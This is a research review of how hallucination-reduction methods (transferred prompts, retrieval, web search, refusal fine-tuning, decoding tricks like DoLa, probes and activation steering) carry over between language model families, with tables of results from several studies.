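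Replacing a model's original prompt with one from another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, a loss of between five and six correct answers in 400. The models gave the same answer as before to 90.4% of the questions, so a typical transferred prompt changed about 38 answers. Moving a prompt from one model to another also had a different effect from moving one the opposite way.

Chlenski and colleagues also found that models agreed more closely with each other under optimized prompts. The average squared correlation between two models' scores rose from 0.385 to 0.48, and the result was almost the same whether the models shared a prompt or each used its own. Such prompts might therefore make one model family less useful as a check on another.

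The chess study gave a more encouraging result. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt from each of seven models and ran it on the seven others, which makes 49 pairs. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. If each pair were an independent coin toss, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

However, the pairs are not independent, and much of the imbalance comes from a single prompt. That prompt came from Jev 1.13, an unusual service that selects a move from a list instead of writing text, and it helped all seven of the other models by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. Without it, the split is 24 to 16, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that prompts generally transfer between models, but better evidence that Jev's prompt does.

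The prompt developed on Jev helped DeepSeek V4 Pro most, raising its accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, or about 17 more puzzles. The best optimizer run directly on DeepSeek averaged 16.3%. The gain from Jev's prompt was therefore about 1.7 times as large (a transfer ratio of 1.7), which suggests that the search on DeepSeek had missed better prompts. Jev had solved only 7.3% of the puzzles with the original instruction, so a weak model can be useful for developing a prompt for a stronger one.

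Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite showed the opposite pattern. Its best optimizer raised its accuracy by 7.6 points, the largest gain in the study, but the resulting prompt made five of the seven other models worse. Some of this contrast may be luck, because Lesort and colleagues chose each model's prompt by its highest score in a single run on the test puzzles, which inflates the score of the model the prompt came from. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, since the gains on Flash Lite held up across repeated runs of several optimizers.

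Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing significant from prompts tuned on it but did gain from some tuned on other models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Claude gave identical answers in every repeat and the researchers therefore counted any change as significant. Their tests measure variation between runs on the same puzzles, not whether a gain would hold on new ones.

Some optimizers may produce prompts that transfer better than others. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, observed that as an optimizer revises a prompt, the prompt accumulates details about particular training questions until further additions stop helping. After five rejected revisions in a row, their optimizer, GRACE, condenses the prompt and replaces specific rules with broader ones. They tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and report that GRACE's prompts transferred to other models better than those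 from rival optimizers. However, a prompt that beats its rivals on a new model can still do worse than one tuned on that model.

### What these tasks can show about hallucination

Chess is a weak test of hallucination because a bad move is not a false statement. A model asked for a move also can't answer that it doesn't know, and many anti-hallucination prompts work by encouraging that answer. ANLI is closer, because judging whether a passage supports a statement is also part of checking an answer against its source. But the researchers scored a choice among three labels, and a model could get better at choosing labels without inventing less in its own writing.

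The numbers therefore can't serve as estimates for hallucination prompts, and a borrowed abstention prompt shouldn't be expected to lower accuracy by 1.4% or to help in 31 of 49 cases. But the tuning process raises the same concern for any task. An optimizer keeps wording because it raised one model's score, and nothing in that process favors wording that other models would respond to in the same way. In chess, a large gain on the original model did not guarantee a gain on others, and there is no obvious reason why hallucination should be different.

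### Would a short caution travel better than a long tuned prompt?

There is good reason to expect the medical caution to transfer better than a tuned prompt. The caution adds information that a model could not otherwise have, that the case notes may be wrong. This is equally relevant to every model, and any model that follows instructions can use it. A tuned prompt mostly corrects the habits of one model. If that model tends to overlook a particular kind of evidence, the optimizer may add a rule about it, which would only distract a model without that weakness. Some of the tuned prompt's original gain may also have been luck in the search.

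The evidence does not show that shorter prompts transfer better. In the chess study, the prompts from Flash Lite's best optimizer averaged only 930 characters, with worked examples making up 78% of the text, while GEPA's best prompts for other models were 2,109 to 3,626 characters long. Yet the prompt that did so much harm on other models came from Flash Lite. Its examples may have been the problem, since the optimizer takes them from the model's own successful attempts.

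In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) tested length more directly. They started with a prompt containing worked examples of turning programming requests into logical formulas. For each of six open-weight models, a program deleted pieces of the examples as long as the model's output stayed the same. They then tried each shortened prompt on the other models. At temperature zero, Llama 3.3 70B needed only about 29 tokens of the examples, but other models given that fragment reproduced the right output less than half the time. Qwen 2.5 32B's version had about 63 tokens and worked on no other model. Gemma 2 9B's version kept about 90 tokens and was 96.7% accurate on the other five.

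Unlike a complete sentence of advice, those fragments leave instructions out. A model can often fill them in from its own habits, but a model with different habits fills them in differently. The medical caution is short because it makes only one point, so a second model has nothing to reconstruct. Clarity and completeness may matter more than length, which would also explain why the long smoking prompt achieved its main aim on all six models.

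The comparison between the caution and the tuned prompts is confounded, because they differed in several ways that could each explain why one did better. The caution was short, general and written by people, and researchers tested it on cases built to contain the error it warns about. The tuned prompts were mostly long, specific and machine-selected, and researchers tested them on chess puzzles and logic questions. A model that accepts invented details in 66% of cases also has far more room to improve than one whose remaining errors come from being unable to find a chess combination.

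A fair experiment would use one hallucination test and vary the prompts' length and origin separately. Each model would receive a short and a long hand-written caution, plus a short and a long prompt tuned on each of the models, including itself. Half the cases would contain an invented detail and half a genuine one, so that a prompt could not score well by making models reject every detail. Four models, with ten prompts each and 300 cases per prompt, would produce 12,000 answers, a little over twice as many as Omar and colleagues collected. None of these studies made that comparison, so it remains a reasonable guess that short cautions transfer better.

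## Does supplying documents help every model family alike?

Retrieval gives a model facts that a cautionary prompt can't. A typical system splits documents into short passages and indexes them. For each question, it ranks the passages by how well they match, using either shared words or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). It then puts the best few in the prompt with the question, and the model answers from them.

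Supplying documents can go wrong at several points. The search may miss the passage that holds the answer, which affects every model that receives the same results. If the search finds the passage, the model may ignore it and answer from memory, or misread it, for example by taking last year's profit for this year's. If the passage covers only part of the question, the model may guess the rest. Ignoring, misreading and guessing are failures of the model, so they are more likely to differ between families.

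That division no longer holds when the model runs the search itself, as assistants with web access often do. The model then chooses the search terms and which results to open, so models from different families may read different documents for the same question.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

To tell a search failure from a model failure, a researcher has to know whether the retrieved passages held the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient. The definition doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so a program can apply it before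 the model replies. For the same reason, a passage with a wrong answer counts as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the definition, after checking that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then examined three public question sets. One of these, Musique, has questions that require combining up to four facts. Although Musique supplies its own passages, they were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Raising the limit on supplied text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens had almost no effect on the share of questions with sufficient passages.

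Passages made all three large models abstain less, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is what retrieval is meant to achieve, since the models also answered more questions correctly. But they often answered wrongly when they should have abstained, and Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of a passage makes a model more confident.

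When the passages were insufficient, Claude abstained more than Gemini or GPT-4o and gave fewer correct answers. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model from Google, gave many more wrong answers than the large models on two of the three question sets. Small models, including one from Mistral, often failed or abstained even when the passages were sufficient, so a better search engine would have solved only part of the problem.

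Making the system abstain whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many good answers, because the models got 35% to 62% of such questions right. Some of these answers came from what the model had learned in training, some from correct guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some from combining a partial passage with that learned knowledge. Joren and colleagues fed the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence rating into a small statistical model and used its output to decide which answers to withhold. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by up to 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma compared with using confidence alone, but there was no gain for Gemma on Musique.

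Those models are now two years old. Dilmegani's newer *HALC-Bench* measures how well a model resists making up evidence when asked for a metric that is absent from a long document. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 94.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score is not directly comparable. In 2024 Claude had been the most cautious of the three large models when the supplied passages were insufficient. The two tests differ, but a family's reputation for caution is clearly not a reliable guide to its newer models. As with the invented details in the medical cases, high scores here don't show how often a model would wrongly say that a real figure was missing.

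### One grounding method on three providers' models

The fullest test of a single method across providers comes from Online-CADCOM, a website that helps engineers choose design software. The site has a list of 82 verified tools, and its developers count recommending any other tool as a hallucination, even if the tool exists. They first tried their method on one OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (2026) extends the test to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

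The method has three parts, which the researchers could switch on and off:

- **Records:** the program adds database entries for the relevant tools and their alternatives, usually 2,000 to 7,000 tokens.
- **Name list:** the prompt lists all 82 tools and tells the model to recommend nothing else.
- **Fixed format:** the model must reply in JSON, a format that software can read, and fill in a name and ID for each tool.

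Each model answered 144 queries per setup, with 12 prompts in each of four engineering fields, repeated three times. Testing three standard models under six setups took 2,592 calls. Three reasoning versions, tested only with everything off and everything on, took another 864. The researchers ran all these tests on one generation of models and then on the next, between late January and mid-February 2026, making 6,912 calls in total. The table gives the share of recommended names that were not on the site's list.

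| Model | No method | Records | Name list | Format only | Records and list | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.7% | 17.6% | 9.7% | 74.0% | 7.5% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 80.0% | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 59.2% | 13.2% | 4.8% | 72.1% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 13.7% | 2.9% | 85.4% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.4% | 26.2% | 15.2% | 82.6% | 16.3% | 13.3% |
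| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.3% | 17.4% | 6.5% | 77.3% | 4.5% | 5.9% |

The full method helped every model, with relative reductions of 79.3% to 94.6% when the reasoning versions are included. The paper's discussion gives the low end as 84.7%, but that figure leaves out the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the method in place, reasoning did not significantly improve results for any provider.

Which family gained most depends on the measure. In the first generation, Claude's rate fell most in percentage points (62.7, against 57.4 for GPT and 55.4 for Gemini) but least in relative terms. Claude had the highest rate both with and without documents.

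All the models received the same prompts, so this study comes closer to testing direct transfer than one that retunes its method for each provider. But the researchers didn't develop a version for Claude, so there is no transfer ratio to calculate. A prompt written for Claude might have removed much or none of its remaining 11% to 13%.

The new generation kept most of the gain but did not reliably increase it. With the full method, OpenAI's rate fell by 2 points, while Anthropic's rose by 2 and Google's by 2.1.

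The fixed format transferred worst. Used alone, it raised the rate in all six models, by about 25 points in GPT-5.2. The researchers argue that a required field for a tool's name pushes the model to fill it, and that without a list the model draws on memory. They haven't tested this, for example by allowing an empty field. Some of the rise may also come from how names were counted, because the program finds nearly every name in a JSON reply but misses more in ordinary prose. It also counted labels such as "Practical Tips" as tools.

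Adding the same format to the records and the name list halved Claude Sonnet 4.5's hallucination rate and slightly reduced Sonnet 4.6's. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A developer who tested only those two might reasonably have dropped the format, even though it helped the Claude models.

A low rate per name can still mean a high rate per answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically recommended 19 tools per answer, and even with the full method, 91.7% of its answers contained at least one name from outside the list. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite typically recommended eight, and 32.6% of its answers contained an off-list name. Someone who has to check every answer would notice this difference much more than the gap between the per-name rates of 13.3% and 5.9%. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 63% per answer, but Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2.5 off-list names per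 answer, which fits 91.7% better.

Very few of these errors seem to have been invented names. The researchers classified the 197 most frequent off-list names, which accounted for about three-quarters of all off-list mentions. Of the classified mentions, 59% were real products that the site doesn't include, such as LTspice and Altium Designer, 23% were near misses for listed tools, and 18% were generic labels. None was a made-up product, although an invented name is unlikely to recur often enough to be among the most frequent. The study therefore mostly measures whether a model keeps to a supplied list when it could name good alternatives outside it. In circuit-board design, which has several famous products, 26.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's recommendations were off the list even with the full method, compared with about 2% in two of the other fields.

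Google's models were small, cheap ones and ran at a lower temperature than the other providers' models. This weakens any ranking of the three providers but not the before-and-after comparison for each. A more important limit is that all 82 names fit in the prompt. A catalogue of 50,000 parts would need a search step to choose which names to show, and that step could leave the right part out of the prompt.

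### Web search in longer conversations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models that did their own searching. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. A judging system built on GPT-5 mini looks up the sources, reads them in full where it can, and checks whether each one exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

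A true statement fails if its citation is invented or its source leaves out a detail. For programming, where models seldom cite anything, the hallucination rate is the share of answers that contain a nonexistent package, import or function.

| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
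| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Both models ran with reasoning. On average, search removed half of Claude's hallucinations and 29% of GPT's, so Claude hallucinated more than GPT without search but less with it. Search helped only Claude in law, lowering its rate by about 12 points, and only GPT in programming, halving its rate. The two small rises in the table could easily be chance. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from medium to high changed its legal score by almost 8 points, far more than search did.

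The results for research papers help explain Claude's larger gain. Search sharply reduced bad references in both models, from 28.1% of claims to 6.4% for GPT and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. But it reduced the rate of claims unsupported by their sources much more for Claude, from 83.9% to 29.5%, than for GPT, from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited encyclopedias and similar sources much more often, while GPT more often cited the papers themselves. Many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so GPT sometimes cited details it couldn't check.

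Claude's advantage may therefore come more from its choice of sources than from how carefully it reads them. An encyclopedia is easier to cite accurately, but a researcher may prefer an answer that cites the original paper. Each model also used its own provider's search tool on default settings, so the experiment compares whole products. Giving both models the same pages would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

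HalluHard reports results for the other families only without search. Their best results were 61.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 75.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, 77.1% for GLM-4.7 and 80.1% for Kimi K2. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini's search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search in their providers' interfaces. A developer can connect those models to an outside search engine, but HalluHard didn't measure how much that would help. It also didn't include Llama.

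Longer conversations add another source of error because the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt, where its mistakes in effect act as supplied documents. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the subjects that required citations, but fell in programming as the questions became narrower.

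### Is search still worth it for newer models?

In a July 2026 post, one of HalluHard's authors said that Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 did better without search. The paper covers neither model, and it found that Claude Opus 4.5 did better with search in every subject except programming. The two models in the post could still differ from Opus 4.5, because most of HalluHard's scores are a share of the claims a model makes, so a model that holds back when it has no documents can score well. Supplying passages can remove much of that restraint, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions in the earlier experiment show.

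Even if search helps, a model can't search for every statement it makes. In the sample that Fan and colleagues used to check their judge, ten answers contained about 120 claims, and the judge could run up to five rounds of searching for each claim. Checking one answer could therefore take about 60 searches. The searches cost only around 11 cents for all ten answers, but a model also has to process the results, and the user has to wait.

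A model that has to choose what to look up may choose badly on the questions where search would help most. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented ones and tended to guess on the obscure ones, perhaps because they had seen a few traces of the subject in training. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more on such questions but made DeepSeek abstain less. A rule that starts a search whenever the model seems unsure might therefore work well in one family and rarely start one in another.

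## Do fine-tuning and internal signals carry over to other models?

Fine-tuning, probes and activation steering work inside the model, so they are tied more closely to one model than prompts or documents are. Because Claude's weights are closed, nearly all the evidence comes from open models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can teach a model when to abstain. The training examples give correct answers to questions the model can answer and refusals to questions it can't, so which questions need a refusal depends on the model.

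Suppose model A can correctly answer 50 of 100 trivia questions and model B can answer 60, with 40 in common. When asked which river runs through Ljubljana, A wrongly answers the Sava, so A's training data pairs the question with "I don't know". B correctly answers the Ljubljanica. Training B on A's data would teach it to decline this question and the 19 others that only B can answer. It would also train B to answer the 10 questions that only A can answer, which encourages guessing. So 30 of the 100 examples, all correct for A, are wrong for B.

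The harm can spread beyond those 30 questions because what B knows doesn't reliably predict which questions in A's data need a refusal. Training will therefore push B toward other patterns, such as refusing questions on certain subjects or refusing more often.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They asked the model each question in a large trivia set ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten responses were right. For every other question, the training answer was a fixed refusal. They built two more datasets the same way, using responses from Mistral 7B and the Chinese model Baichuan 2 7B, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama on each. The table gives shares of 11,313 test questions.

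| Training data built for | Correct answers | Justified refusals | Needless refusals | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B itself | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

Llama gave fewer wrong answers after training on data from Mistral or Baichuan than after training on its own, but mostly because it refused almost everything. Before training, it had answered 45% of the test questions correctly in all ten attempts. It refused 43% of those questions after training on its own data, 61% after training on Mistral's, and 81% after training on Baichuan's.

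Cheng and colleagues' main measure counts both correct answers and justified refusals. Llama scored 66.9% on it with only a prompt telling it to admit ignorance. Training on Llama's own data raised the score to 74.8% and training on Mistral's raised it to 69.0%, but training on Baichuan's lowered it to 61.9%. Measured from the prompt's score, the transfer ratio is about 0.26 for Mistral's data and −0.64 for Baichuan's, so a developer with only Baichuan's data would have done better to use the prompt without training.

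Some of this loss may come from differences in how many refusals the datasets contained, rather than from mismatched knowledge. The Mistral and Baichuan datasets contained more refusals than Llama's, which would make any model more reluctant to answer. Removing refusals until all three datasets had the same share of refusals would separate the two effects, but Cheng and colleagues didn't do this.

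The training method also contributes to the needless refusals. When the researchers used Llama's own data for preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, correct answers rose to 39.3% and the main score to 77.9%. Although another model's training data suited Llama poorly, the habit of refusing carried over well to new questions. On a set of real Google searches, ordinary fine-tuning on Llama's own data beat the prompt by 8.5 points, a slightly larger margin than on the trivia questions.

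No one appears to have repeated this test on 2026 models. The problem should remain, and it should also arise within model families. Larger models know more, so data built for one Llama model would contain refusals that a larger Llama doesn't need.

### Training against invented software packages

Training data that describes the world instead of the model, such as which software packages exist, should be easier to share between models. Programmers install packages (ready-made pieces of code) by name from public registries, and models often recommend names that aren't registered when asked for code. An attacker can register such a name and upload malicious code, which then runs on the computer of anyone who installs the package.

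Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found that 19.7% of 2.23 million packages recommended by 16 models did not exist. They tried several mitigations on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama for programming. Retrieval added five statements about relevant real packages to the prompt. In self-refinement, the model judged whether the packages it recommended were valid and, if it decided they weren't, tried again up to five times. The table gives the share of recommended packages that did not exist.

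| Model | No mitigation | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% |
| CodeLlama | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% |

Every method reduced hallucinations in both models, but the gains were uneven. Retrieval halved CodeLlama's hallucination rate and cut DeepSeek's by a quarter. Self-refinement did almost nothing for CodeLlama because that model tends to classify any package as valid, including ones it made up. Fine-tuning cut DeepSeek's rate by 83% and CodeLlama's by 61%.

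Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 560,000 valid responses from their earlier tests. Each model had written at most 38,400 code samples in those tests, so most of its training examples must have come from other models. Using other models' responses did not cause the problems that borrowed refusals caused for Llama, presumably because whether a package exists does not depend on which model names it.

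Fine-tuning also made both models worse at solving programming problems, by different amounts. On HumanEval, a standard set of such problems, DeepSeek's share of working solutions fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, while CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. DeepSeek had the larger relative reduction in invented packages, but its HumanEval score fell by half. A developer who had tried the method only on CodeLlama would have had little warning of such a large drop.

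A smaller change to the weights may do less damage. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method, BOUND, on DeepSeekCoder, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. For each model, BOUND uses prompts that led the model to name both real and invented packages. It calculates which parts of the network most affect the preference for the invented names and trains small additions to the weights there. The training rewards the real names, penalizes the invented ones and discourages other changes in the model's output.

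BOUND cut the rate of invented packages by 65.4% on new prompts, but by only 12.8% when the models had to write whole programs. Much of the gain therefore didn't carry over to a related task, even on the same model. The additions BOUND makes to a model average 731 kilobytes and are specific to that model. The procedure can be repeated on another open model, but the trained additions can't simply be copied to it.

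### One internal method on eight models

Some white-box methods, such as DoLa, need no training. A model's early layers already contain a rough prediction of the next token, which later layers refine. To choose each token, DoLa compares the early and later predictions and favors tokens that become more likely in the later layers, on the theory that factual knowledge enters there.

In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested DoLa and other defenses on eight small models from five families. They kept each defense's setting the same for every model, so the experiment tests whether one setting works across families. The table shows the share of recommended Python packages that did not exist.

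| Model | No defense | Registry entries supplied | Self-refinement | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 35.6% | 18.3% | 36.2% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12.6% | 9.4% | 26.4% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24.1% | 7.9% | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1% | 6.7% | 10.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 20.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4% | 11.3% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 7.7% | 16.9% | 13.2% |
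| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.2% | 11.5% | 22.3% | 13.5% |

In Python, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B started with almost the same hallucination rate. DoLa cut Qwen's rate by more than half but more than doubled DeepSeek's. It also raised the rate for both DeepSeek models in the other three programming languages tested.

The supplied registry entries helped all eight models in Python but made seven of the eight worse in JavaScript. That suggests a fault in the JavaScript search, which a developer could notice by testing almost any model and fix for all of them. DoLa's failure, by contrast, depended on the model family, so results on Qwen did not predict results on DeepSeek.

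Djire and colleagues did not retune DoLa for DeepSeek, and a different choice of layers might have made it work. They also tested a variant that makes the comparison only when the model is uncertain. With this variant, the rates for the two DeepSeek models were 66.3% and 41.4%, lower than with DoLa but still far above those with no defense. Since the variant kept DoLa's other settings, the layer comparison seems to be at least part of the problem.

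Self-refinement also shows why a result for one model shouldn't be generalized to its family. It did almost nothing for CodeLlama in the earlier study but was the best defense for Llama 3.1 8B in this one. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B improved with it in the earlier study but got much worse in this one. The two studies used different prompts and settings, which evidently mattered at least as much as which model was used.

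### Probes that read another model's text

In its simplest form, a probe (the small classifier that reads a model's activations) calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b so that p is high for hallucinated tokens and low for the rest.

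Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true item. Suppose a probe scores two invented names 0.9 and 0.4, and two real names 0.5 and 0.1. The invented name scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

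Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each name, date and citation and labeled it as supported or not. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also trained small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which compares several sampled answers, reached only 0.71.

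They then tested whether a probe built on one model could catch another's hallucinations. They trained a probe of the second kind on each of five models (two Llamas, a Gemma, a Qwen and a Mistral) and tested it on text from all five. The AUC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that on the model's own. Training data also transferred well. A probe on Mistral scored within 0.02 of its usual AUC when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's labeled text instead of Mistral's.

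A difference in the labels may explain the contrast with refusal training. An invented citation is false whichever model wrote it, so labeled text from one model is useful for training a probe on another. In refusal training, "I don't know" was the right response only for the model whose knowledge the researchers had measured.

In these cross-model tests, each probe stayed in its original model. That model processed the second model's text, and the probe read the resulting activations. A model from one family can therefore help check text from another. This could work for Claude, since an open model needs only Claude's text, but it requires running an additional model over every answer.

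Obeso and colleagues did not test their probes on text written by Claude. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, which suggests that Claude's text would be harder. A larger model may include a true but obscure detail that a smaller one has not learned, and the probe may then flag it as invented. The knowledge gap between a current Claude model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama is probably wider than any in the experiment. All five models date from 2024 or January 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer families.

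Even on a model's own text, the probes are only modestly accurate. The best ones caught about 70% of hallucinated items in long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. If an answer contained 100 names and 20 were invented, such a probe would flag about 14 invented names and 8 real ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false. The labels were also imperfect. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labeling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

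A probe can reduce hallucinations if the system abstains whenever the probe's score is too high. Obeso and colleagues tried this on short factual questions and found that reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

Changing the type of text can hurt a probe more than changing the model. For *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes on prewritten pairs of true and false answers. The probes reached an AUC of 0.943 on Qwen 2.5 7B. When the researchers applied the average difference between true and false answers to text Qwen had generated, the AUC was 0.477, no better than guessing. Obeso and colleagues trained on generated text, which may be one reason their probes held up.

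The subject and format of the questions also matter. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained probes on four sets of medical questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on one set of entrance-exam questions had an AUC of 0.859 on that set but 0.630 on questions about research papers. For BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral, the same change of questions lowered the AUC from 0.722 to 0.491. A hospital would therefore need to test a probe on its own kind of question before considering which company's model wrote the answer.

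### Moving the probe itself

Copying a probe's weights from one model into another is a much harder test than using the probe on new text in the original model. The list of weights, w, may not be the right length for the new model, as with the two sizes of Llama 3.1.

A probe trained on one model may not work on another, even if both models produce the same number of activations. Llama 3.1 8B and BioMistral both have 14,336 values at the point in each layer where Vankadaru and colleagues attached their probes, so a probe from one would fit the other. But training starts from random weights, and nothing makes two separately trained networks use the same position for the same purpose. If the first activation in model A rises for unfamiliar names and the first activation in model B rises for French text, a probe that relies on that activation in A will flag French text when copied to B.

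The best layer also varies between models. Vankadaru and colleagues found the clearest signal at layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 17 in BioMistral. Lee and colleagues, using different data, found that the best layers were 14 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen.

A researcher could try to learn a formula that converts one model's activations into another's by running the same passages through both. This requires access to both models' activations, so Claude's customers can't do it. The conversion should be easier between a model and its fine-tuned version, because the fine-tuned version starts from the original's weights. None of these probe studies tested moving a probe's weights from one model family to another.

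Calling a probe model-agnostic usually means that the method works on different models, not that a probe trained on one works on another. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, describe their probe, CLAP, as "agnostic to the LLM" and test it on five models. They train a new probe for each, so the results support the method's generality but not direct transfer. Four of the five models are Llama 3.1, the original Llama, and its fine-tuned versions Alpaca and Vicuna, so the test covers only two families, Llama and Gemma.

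CLAP can limit the damage from methods like DoLa. The system first generates an ordinary answer and uses DoLa only if the probe flags that answer. Across the models and question sets, this gave on average 4.7% more hallucination-free answers than using DoLa every time. A developer would still need a separately trained probe for each model.

### Steering a model away from false answers

If a probe can find a hallucination in the activations, changing those activations might prevent it. Activation steering usually computes a direction, v, by subtracting the average activations for true answers from the average for false ones. During generation, the program replaces the activation h with h + αv, where a negative α pushes the model away from the pattern associated with false answers.

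This assumes that the pattern helps cause the false answer. It could instead be a by-product, in which case a probe could detect it well but changing it would not affect the answer.

Lee and colleagues found that pushing layer 18 of Qwen 2.5 7B toward the false-answer direction made the model less truthful, and removing that direction made it more truthful. They tested this on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They compared the effects with those of ten random directions, since any large disturbance might change the answers.

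In medicine, Vankadaru and colleagues found no such effect. They tested three medical models and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B on four question sets, for 16 comparisons. Their probes detected hallucinations with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.86. They also tried several kinds of steering, including the difference between averages that Lee and colleagues used. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 16 comparisons showed a significant advantage over the controls.

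Changing the neurons (individual units of the network) most associated with hallucination altered the output only slightly more than changing random ones. The difference was 0.0042, with a confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not help either. Some comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect a moderate effect, but the larger comparisons also showed no benefit. Each intervention changed only one layer, so steering several layers at once might still work.

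These results don't show that steering works on Qwen and fails on Llama. Lee and colleagues report the steering test only for Qwen, and Vankadaru and colleagues didn't include Qwen. One test also used prewritten answers about popular myths, while the other used medical exam questions, where the model may lack the fact. Steering could make a model more likely to choose an answer it already has some knowledge of, but it can't supply a drug dose the model never learned. Running both sets of questions on both models would separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

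The gain on Qwen also may not extend to ordinary writing, because Lee and colleagues derived the direction from prewritten answers. It could no longer detect hallucinations when Qwen wrote its own text, and they did not test whether it could still steer that text.

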